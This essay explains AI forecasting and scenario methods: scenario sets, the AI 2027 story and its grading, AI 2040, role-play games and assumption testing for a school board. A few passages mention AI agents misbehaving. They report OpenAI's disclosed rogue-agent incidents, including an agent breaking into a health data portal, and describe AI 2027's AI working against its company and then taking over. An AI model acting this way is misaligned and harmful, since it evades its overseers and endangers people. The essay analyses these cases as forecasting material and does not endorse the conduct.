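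Some of what Diplomacy describes about the control of AI systems has also happened early. Özcan and colleagues place the rogue agent in late 2027 and a safety-minded company's call for a pause in February 2029. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In one case, an agent broke into a government health data portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. These events are smaller than those in the story, where one shocking incident leads governments to pool their research money within months. A run of minor incidents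 might eventually have the same effect, or people might get used to them.

### Whether fast ageing is a fault

The lowest of the OECD's scenarios for 2030 was already ruled out when it was published, largely because its ceiling was only twice the current horizon. If the trend holds, such a ceiling lasts for exactly one doubling, which took seven months at the old rate and takes less than four at the new one. Four months passed between the OECD's last evidence and its publication date. Any method that involves interviews and review would have the same trouble, and the remedy is to recalculate often. The OECD's upper scenario classes still cover what happened in 2026.

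The meaning of a stall also depends on the date. Cass-Beggs and da Mota define it once as AI in 2030 that is similar to AI in 2025, and elsewhere as AI barely better than today's. Events have ruled out the first scenario, but the second remains possible until 2030. By the OECD's formula, a stall that began in December 2026 would leave AI with a horizon of about two working weeks instead of 4 hours. A school board that prepared for AI with a 4-hour horizon would be badly unprepared for AI with a two-week one.

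Each British scenario combines several uncertainties, a problem that more frequent revision won't fix. Slow Burn combines slow progress, low adoption and few job losses. A reader who hears that AI has settled the Riemann hypothesis may discard the whole scenario, including the low adoption, which describes 2026 quite well. The office left out the combination that the year's figures most resemble, very capable AI with modest use.

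Low use of very capable AI may not last. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that even if AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, it would go on transforming the economy for years as organisations learned to use it, much as they did with electricity. If they are right, low use is a stage on the way to one of the other scenarios. The board would then need to know how long that stage will last in schools, and none of the four sets was designed to answer that.

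## Following one AI future in detail

A set of contrasting scenarios gives a school board several futures to prepare for, but little idea of how long each stage on the way will last. Some AI forecasters instead write out a single path. They put dates and numbers on every step, keep asking what would happen next, and look for the point where the story stops making sense. A reader who disagrees can name the step they reject. A story this detailed will be wrong somewhere, and the forecasters learn from where it goes wrong and by how much.

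### From a blog post to AI 2027

The best-known example began in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, with Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Kokotajlo wrote a history of AI in 2022, then wrote 2023 as though that history had happened, and continued year by year to 2026. He pointed out that most authors arrange a story to reach an ending they have already chosen, which is not how real events unfold. Several times he kept a development he found implausible because he couldn't think of anything better.

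In his unfinished draft of 2027, AI took over. He found that part confusing to write and published the rest without it. He later described the missing ending publicly because readers who thought advanced AI was more than twenty years away had told him the story seemed about right. He thought they hadn't noticed what would have to follow from the story.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and scores 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. Accuracy fell as the predictions looked further ahead, from 7 out of 9 fully right for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions were more accurate than those about society. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo.

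In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the rest of Kokotajlo's predictions with him. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that developers would get better answers by letting models run for longer and having several work together, and that AI assistants would become properly useful in 2026. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which he now thinks he basically got wrong. He was too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also predicted that assistants would play video games with their users, and he admits that a little arithmetic about the cost would have ruled this out.

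This is an impressive record, but people still talk about the post partly because so much of it came true. A fair test of the method would also grade the detailed AI stories from 2021 that people have forgotten.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to finish the story. The nonprofit published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

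In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 the agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. Early in 2027 China steals the company's best model. The agents take over coding and then research, and each generation builds a better one in less time, a feedback loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. It produces superintelligence by December 2027. Shortly before that, a leaked memo reveals signs that OpenBrain's AI is working against the company, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to slow down. If they keep racing, the AI builds a robot economy and kills nearly everyone in 2030. If they slow down, people stay in control, though *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, describes a world run by a small group of technology owners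 and officials.

The team thought the race ending more likely. Lifland explained the second ending in *50*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). The team wanted to show what success might look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem too sure of it. They also tried to write a version in which the world pauses long enough to make AI safe even if that turns out to be hard, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. In the published second ending, a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough.

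Lifland also warned that a story comes out too calm if its author picks the most likely event at every step. Suppose a shocking event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. He thinks AI 2027 probably has too few surprises. However, the surprises an author does choose will nearly always be the wrong ones. For example, AI 2027 commits to one account of its AI's goals, which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

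### What the authors claimed about 2027

The authors called 2027 their modal year, the single year in which they thought AI was most likely to surpass people, though many readers took the title as a prediction that it would happen then. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the following decades. Her modal year is 2027, but her median is 2028, and she thinks there is a 75% chance that AI won't surpass people in 2027.

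The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the forecasters' actual median dates for AGI. Kokotajlo's was 2027 when the team began the first draft, 2028 at publication and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's was 2031 at publication and 2035 by January 2026. At the launch, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five futures would be slower.

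Several newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26 that the authors had moved their predicted date for the end of the world later. The newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old modal year with new medians, some of them Lifland's rather than Kokotajlo's. In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier, and Kokotajlo changed his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

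*AI 2027* is partly to blame for the confusion. Its title names a year and stayed the same after the lead author's median had moved, and it had no prominent note about modes and medians until November 2025. Alexander admitted that the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

### Grading the story and shifting its dates

Unlike the sets of scenarios, a dated story lets forecasters compare each dated prediction with events and estimate a pace, which is the speed of real progress divided by its speed in the story. If a milestone due after 6 months takes 9, the pace is 6/9, or about 67%. Forecasters then divide the story's time to each later event by that pace, so an event due after 20 months should take 30.

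The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February, put the pace at about 65% for predictions with numbers and judged most of the others to be on track. These were some of the figures:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue at its end-of-2025 rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
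| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score started at 72% and rose by only 2.5 of the 13 percentage points expected. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario, while the graders put valuation growth at 44% of the scenario's pace. The two financial measures averaged 80% of that pace, although neither was close to 80%.

To shift the dates, take April 2025 as the starting point. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, so it begins 21 months after the start and ends after 33. At a pace of 65%, it begins after 21/0.65, or about 32 months, which is December 2027. It ends after 33/0.65, or about 51 months, in mid-2029. Other paces from the two gradings give quite different dates:

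| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The first four rows all come from the February data. The graders had 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave 58% to 66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. If, for example, the seven computing predictions ran at 100% and the other eight, in four categories, all ran at 50%, the average over predictions would be (7 × 100% + 8 × 50%)/15, or 73%, and the average over categories would be (100% + 4 × 50%)/5, or 60%. The AI Futures Project prefers averaging over categories because it thinks what AI can do with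 a given amount of computing power is more uncertain, and more important, than the amount. This is reasonable, but it puts the end of the takeoff between six and 17 months later, depending on which averages are compared.

The result also depends on which forecast the graders compare reality with. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete at 80% success grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the authors' forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in a graph they had shared publicly. The graph contained an error, which a critic who writes as titotal had pointed out. Nobody could have found the mistake if the authors had published only a vague claim about rapid progress.

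Dividing by a pace works badly when progress is delayed rather than slow. The lowest score in February, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors had decided that this speed-up was smaller in early 2025 than they first thought, though it then rose about as steeply as they had expected. A train that leaves ten minutes late but travels at normal speed will be ten minutes late at every station. Someone who knew only that it reached the first station after 20 minutes instead of 10 would calculate a pace of 50% and expect it to be hours late at the end of a long journey.

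The AI Futures Project also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After it accounted for this, its February estimate for the takeoff became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second grading, which put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's. At 75%, full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the rise probably reflects faster progress, since revenue had moved further ahead of the story and valuations had caught up. But the graders had also dropped old predictions, including the badly missed mid-2025 coding score, so the two results aren't quite comparable. The biggest numerical miss was on how much the public cares about AI, as measured by one survey. The story also has China merging its AI companies into a national project in mid-2026, but the graders saw no sign of that.

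By late 2026, revenue was ahead of the story's forecast for the end of the year, but reported coding ability was behind it. The story had the leading company earning $55 billion a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026). The model behind the story also implied that AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% success. The longest time horizon reported by late 2026 was about one working week, and METR's headline figures use the easier standard of 50% success.

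### Writing out a policy to find its faults

The same technique can test a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone with a proposal write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everybody in the story is still acting in their own interests. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, scenario scrutiny is a way to find the weak points in one plan.

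Suppose someone proposes to win the AI race against China. To tell that story in detail, they have to say what the winner does with a one-year lead, and many supporters of the race have no answer. Or suppose they propose retraining workers whom AI replaces, as governments did after earlier waves of automation. If AI can do all mental work, they have to say what other jobs those workers would do and why AI won't soon do those too.

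A school board could try this on a proposal to win families back by giving every pupil the AI tutor that the church hall uses. In the story, the tutor arrives in classrooms in September 2027, and by November the pupils like it. The company earns more per pupil from parents than from a bulk contract, so in January it offers the pupils' families a discount on the full service at home. By summer, more families have left. The board had assumed that the company would stop looking for customers once it signed the contract. The board could add a clause against marketing to pupils' families, then rewrite the story to look for other problems.

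The AI Futures Project found a fault of this kind in its own work. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in its story before either had an AI that could replace its best programmers. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and raised its priority in their actual recommendations.

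The AI Futures Project concedes that a plan that survives may still be bad, and a fluent writer can make a poor one look good. One reader objected to the question about interests, saying that political leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The project allows for this but wants the story to explain why whenever someone acts against their own interests.

The resulting scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the authors stipulate that America makes only good decisions, but have every other country follow its own interests and cheat when cheating benefits it.

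The two governments don't trust each other, so they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and they assume that a government would hide the other 1.5% and use them to build a dangerous AI. If software didn't improve, a computation that takes all the chips two months would take the hidden ones about eleven years (2/0.015 months), and the authors also calculate that it would take more than a decade. The agreement therefore gives the governments time but can't last forever, so under the plan, AIs about as capable as the best human experts spend the later 2030s working out how to make superintelligence safe.

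Even this slower path is fast by normal standards. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, on this path, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The rule about America lets the scenario examine in detail whether a deal could survive cheating, but the rule also assumes that an American government would offer one. A reader of the announcement asked why a government frightened enough to make the deal would leave the AI companies in private hands, when seizing them would be simpler and more popular. By the scenario's own test, leaving them in private hands is a step where somebody may not be following their interests.

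### Letting players make the path

An author who writes every part of a scenario can't easily be surprised by it. In a role-play exercise, different people decide what each government and company does, and their choices determine the path. The best-documented AI example is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies developing ever more powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Races between the teams tended to make the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

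The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a shorter exercise, which the group has run more than 30 times. It lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. It starts in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, when an American company has an AI that outperforms its best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it is the last in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, and whether the AI does what people want varies from game to game. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a world war.

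We can't infer much from these counts about how likely such events are in reality. The game begins with China holding a stolen model, so it's unsurprising that cyberattacks always follow. Players also know that the game is about superintelligence and that they have only an afternoon. Thirty games with the same opening and designers are much weaker evidence than thirty independent cases would be. The exercises are more useful for finding moves that nobody had thought of. For example, someone proposing a treaty can learn from watching a player acting as the Chinese government break it in the first hour.

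### Whether one vivid path crowds out the others

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. A detailed story makes one future easy to picture, even though each added detail makes the whole story less likely. The AI Futures Project says that perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario is anchoring on it. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures, and says it wants to write many scenarios with different starting points.

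Kokotajlo told Collier that stories complement ordinary forecasts rather than replace them. Writing a future out in full can show him that it is more coherent than he thought, or that it has gaps he can't fill. It also helps people arguing about abstractions such as a "fast takeoff" find out whether they mean the same thing.

The AI 2027 team also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative, to encourage competing stories. Lifland told Filan that the alternatives weren't as exciting as he had wanted, and that the title made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. AI 2027 reached millions of readers, including the American vice president, and no competing story came close. So the objection is at least partly right about what happened, whatever the team intended. The school board could protect itself by writing a second path before it discusses the first, while the first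 is still easy to set aside.

*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known rival view, makes an argument instead of telling a story. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published it in April 2025, the same month AI 2027 appeared. It argues that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and intelligence alone can't overcome every obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a joint essay with the AI 2027 team for the magazine *Asterisk* about where they agree. Both groups expect AI to behave much like a normal technology until somebody builds very strong general AI, and think it would stop being normal if that happened soon. They also agree that an intelligence explosion inside a company, hidden from the public, would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

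If the two views predict much the same events until then, the accuracy of AI 2027 so far does little to show which is right. AI 2027 says that its account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and that its account from 2027 on is far less certain. It says the steps from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything could plausibly go five times faster or slower than in the story. Lifland does expect some evidence to separate the two views before strong general AI arrives, but he thinks it will be easy to misread.

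## Using scenarios to test the assumptions behind forecasts and plans

Scenario scrutiny finds the step at which a plan fails, but only in a future the planner has chosen, and that choice may be the mistake. *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* (Lang and Ramírez, 2024) uses Britain's railways to show how a ghost scenario can go unnoticed. In July 2022, the air temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time. Rails heated to 62°C and bent, and operators cancelled trains or slowed them to 60 miles an hour. Engineers set British track to be free of stress at a rail temperature of 27°C, a figure based on past summers. Lang and Ramírez describe 27°C as the highest air temperature the network was built for, which can't be quite right because most British summers are hotter. The engineers had still built an assumption about the climate into the track itself, where nobody planning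 a timetable would come across it.

Lang and Ramírez add that ordinary planning tools leave the ghost scenario untested. A list of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats usually covers current competitors and rules, and war games are usually set in the world the players already know.

### Finding a plan's ghost scenario

Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, start from the ghost scenario instead of a blank sheet. Their approach comes down to four steps:

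1. Collect the plan's assumptions about the outside world from strategy papers, board minutes and interviews with the people in charge.
2. Choose the few that carry the plan.
3. Ask what change outside the organisation would make each of these false.
4. Build a scenario around that change, and compare how the plan does there with how it does in the ghost scenario.

The school board's papers on its ten-year software contract might assume that pupil numbers will hold steady, that the supplier's tutor will stay as good as its rivals, and that the law will keep allowing it. To decide which assumptions to test with scenarios, the board can suppose that each one is false and ask whether it would still sign. It probably would with 5% fewer pupils. It would not sign if it expected free tutors to overtake the product in two years, so the assumption about the tutor's quality needs a scenario. That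 assumption could fail because a free model becomes good enough to replace the product, or because the supplier stops improving the tutor once it has the contract.

Fazer, a Finnish maker of sweets, bread and plant-based drinks, began with inside-out questions, such as what it would do about a "double digit volume drop". Ramirez and colleagues report that its planners found these too self-centred. The planners instead interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers agreed the business held, many of them about raw materials. The management team helped narrow the list to three or four. In March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days on eight of the 15, and a month later the planners had about six scenarios, then dropped a few. Fazer had thought of climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions. In one scenario, the world's countermeasures failed and harvests of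 the crops Fazer buys suffered, which led the company to look at projections of where those crops will grow.

Unum Limited, which insures British employees through their employers, began its scenario work in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to employment from AI. This expectation was the "ghost scenario". At a one-day workshop, whose participants included a recent executive of a close competitor, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates high-skilled jobs and that it displaces workers widely. They then had to work out a sequence of events leading to a given outcome by 2040. The final set included the ghost scenario and three others that varied how much AI changes the demand for workers and how far the government intervenes, both of which matter a great deal to a company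 whose customers are employers.

Both companies used language models. Unum prompted one to act as an expert scenario planner and generate arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources. Staff then read the sources themselves. Fazer used one for a second opinion on whether each scenario was plausible and had outside experts review the results. The models also turned workshop notes into stories, and Unum made three-minute videos from them. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed for these outputs by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum.

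These savings apply only to the writing and the videos. The thinking still took people's time, and Fazer's workshop alone used 40 working days of senior people's time. If writing up the scenarios by hand would have taken eight days, AI saved four. Concentrating on a few assumptions probably saved more. The estimates come from an article that one employee of each company helped to write, and the article doesn't compare either company with a similar one that planned in the usual way.

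### The ghost scenario in the time horizon trend

A forecast can have a ghost scenario too. Suppose a forecaster starts with a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, in November 2026 and assumes it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports. The horizon then reaches H hours after 3.6 × log₂(H/40) months. A working month (167 hours) is about two doublings away, and a working year (2,000 hours) is between five and six. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that METR's own projections were "just extrapolating the trend" and did not account for real-world factors or changes in computing power.

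The forecast rests on at least four assumptions: computing power keeps growing steadily, it keeps bringing the same returns, the time horizon goes on measuring something useful, and no government or agreement halts progress. Reversing them one at a time gives these dates:

| What changes | Working-month tasks | Working-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| Computing power grows half as fast | February 2028 | April 2030 |
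| AI's help with research doubles the pace | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Horizons on real work are 33 times shorter | January 2029 | February 2030 |
| Developers agree on a cap that cuts the pace to 52% | January 2028 | February 2030 |

The second row uses a result from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need computing power. When computing power grows more slowly, so do both factors. The horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power doubles the horizon's doubling time.

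Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a working month moved from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and seven years later at 80% success. The most distant milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. These projections used the old doubling time of seven months. On the newer trend, AI would reach working-month tasks in mid-2027, before the slowdown begins, so the slowdown would not delay them.

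Whitfill and colleagues checked the model on two families of open models, each with several sizes trained by the same method. A single slope linking computing power to the horizon explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had trained each size. The line flattened for the largest models, and the researchers don't call the evidence decisive.

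Returns to computing power could rise or fall. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tasks that take people weeks include another range of nearly equal difficulty, the horizon will rise sharply when models reach it, even if the pace of research doesn't change.

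There is also evidence that returns have already risen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which it attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR study in which four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, only computing power limits research, so the model leaves out any speedup from AI help.

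Naam disputes the third assumption in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Similarly, METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark.

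A constant gap matters less than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of delay, if it also applies at 50% success. Part of the gap may also come from how people time the tasks. METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the rest adds only about six months of delay. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would be more serious, because the horizon on real work would then take longer to double and fall further behind every year.

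The last row of the table concerns politics. In *OpenAI's Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next. OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing its major mathematical results. With natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct next word or piece of a word.

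A cap on pretraining loss would leave developers free to improve the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also raises this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability rose 52% as fast among open reasoning models with the same pretraining loss as it did among the best open models overall, with a confidence interval from 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore halve the pace of progress at most, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models. A forecaster who assumes that capabilities would stay flat after a political halt should also consider a scenario in which they keep improving more slowly.

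A forecast can get the date right even when several of its assumptions are wrong. If computing power grew half as fast as assumed while AI doubled the pace of research, the two errors would cancel out and working-month tasks would still arrive in July 2027, as forecast.

### Surprises in both directions

Forecasts that have already come due show which assumptions people tend to miss. At the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by AI Digest about the coming year. Most had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse the results:

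| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
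| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, several people argued that scores usually rise quickly to the top once they start climbing. They expected scores close to 90%, about as high as the test allows, but models fell short of that. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring unwelcome attention. Nobody could have tested that assumption about companies by studying the models.

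The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. It started from OpenAI's August 2024 figure of $4.7 billion, but the actual rate at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8 times. Checking the date of each number would have quickly exposed the outdated figure, but catching the growth error would have required imagining customers buying AI much faster than before.

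One question contained a ghost scenario, the assumption that OpenAI would keep rating how well its models can persuade people. The question asked whether OpenAI would raise that rating, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

The largest recent surprise is that pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should slow down. The usual formula is loss = E + a/C^k, where C is computing power, E is a floor set by the randomness of the text, and a and k are constants. If C grows by the same percentage every year, the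 distance to the floor also shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss falls by less each year.

The ratio may be high partly because measured progress was slow in the earlier years. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in 2024 to how it splits text into pieces. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the ratio too high. It would not affect the steep fall since February 2026, because the change came two years earlier.

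### A table of regrets

A plan needs a slightly different test from a forecast, because the board can change the plan without knowing which assumptions will fail. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi applies this to the date of superintelligence. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

The school board could sign the ten-year contract, buy one year at a time at a higher price, or buy nothing. In the ghost scenario, the tutor stays useful and legal for ten years. In the second future, free tutors overtake it within two years, and in the third, a new law bans it. The figures below are invented. Each cell shows the board's net gain over ten years in millions of dollars, with its regret in brackets. Regret is how much more the board would have gained from the best option for that future.

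| Option | Stays useful | Overtaken | Banned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year contract | 20 (0) | −6 (14) | −10 (10) | 14 |
| One-year contracts | 12 (8) | 8 (0) | −2 (2) | 8 |
| No contract | 0 (20) | 5 (3) | 0 (0) | 20 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means buying one year at a time, since the board would never miss out on more than $8 million. A board that looked only at the worst outcome in each row would buy nothing, because only that option can't lose money, but it could then miss out on $20 million.

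The rule is too cautious when the board has good reason to think one future much more likely than the others. Suppose the tutor has an 80% chance of staying useful and the other two futures have a 10% chance each. The ten-year contract is then worth $14.4 million on average and the one-year contracts $10.2 million, so following the rule costs an average of $4.2 million. With these figures, the long contract has the higher average whenever the tutor's chance of staying useful is above 58%. The rule also makes little sense for small purchases that the board repeats many times, because a few bad results hardly matter if the average is good.

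The rule's choice also depends on which futures the board includes. Suppose it adds one in which the tutor stays useful but the supplier raises its prices for customers without a long contract, so that the three options gain 20, 4 and 0. The largest regret for one-year contracts rises to 16, and the rule now selects the ten-year contract, even if the board thinks the price rise has only a one-in-a-thousand chance. A board using the rule therefore has to exclude far-fetched futures first, which requires a rough judgement of probability.

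Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, tests a plan against far more than three futures. Analysts build a computer model of the decision and run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of prices, dates and laws. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run it again. Somebody has to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about, but only at the end.

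With one unknown, the board can do this by hand. Suppose the tutor provides $3 million of benefits for each year, T, that it stays useful and legal. The long contract costs $10 million whatever happens, and one-year contracts cost $1.8 million each. In millions of dollars, the long contract gains 3T − 10 and the one-year contracts gain 1.2T, so the long contract is better only if T is more than about five and a half years. It loses money if T is less than three years and four months, though a right to cancel after three years would remove most of that loss. The board now needs to judge only whether this product will last until the middle of 2032, rather than the whole future of AI in schools. But a computer can vary only the factors in its model, so analysts who have never heard of the church hall will not find that failure.

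### Whether a scenario can refute anything

One objection is that people can invent a scenario to challenge any assumption. They can imagine a world in which computing power stops growing or parents turn against screens, and a language model told to argue against an assumption will always produce an argument. If every forecast fails in some imaginable world, finding such a world does not help anyone judge a particular forecast.

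A scenario can show how much a conclusion depends on an assumption, but only evidence can show whether the assumption is true, for example whether computing power will slow down. Some assumptions matter far more than others. A five-per-cent fall in pupil numbers would not change the board's decision, but free tutors would overturn it. Halving the growth of computing power delays the forecast date for working-year tasks by 21 months. A forecaster who has calculated these effects knows which assumption is worth a week of research.

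An informative challenge should therefore change the answer by a calculable amount and give a cause with observable consequences. "The trend might break" does neither. Whitfill and colleagues' challenge meets both conditions because it includes a reason for a slowdown, a rough starting date and a size for the effect, and anyone can watch whether OpenAI's spending follows its plans.

In the dispute over pretraining loss, for example, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the sudden fall. It suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of computing power available. OpenAI's explanation is similar. It mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation only to a smaller extent, although AI has made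 meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

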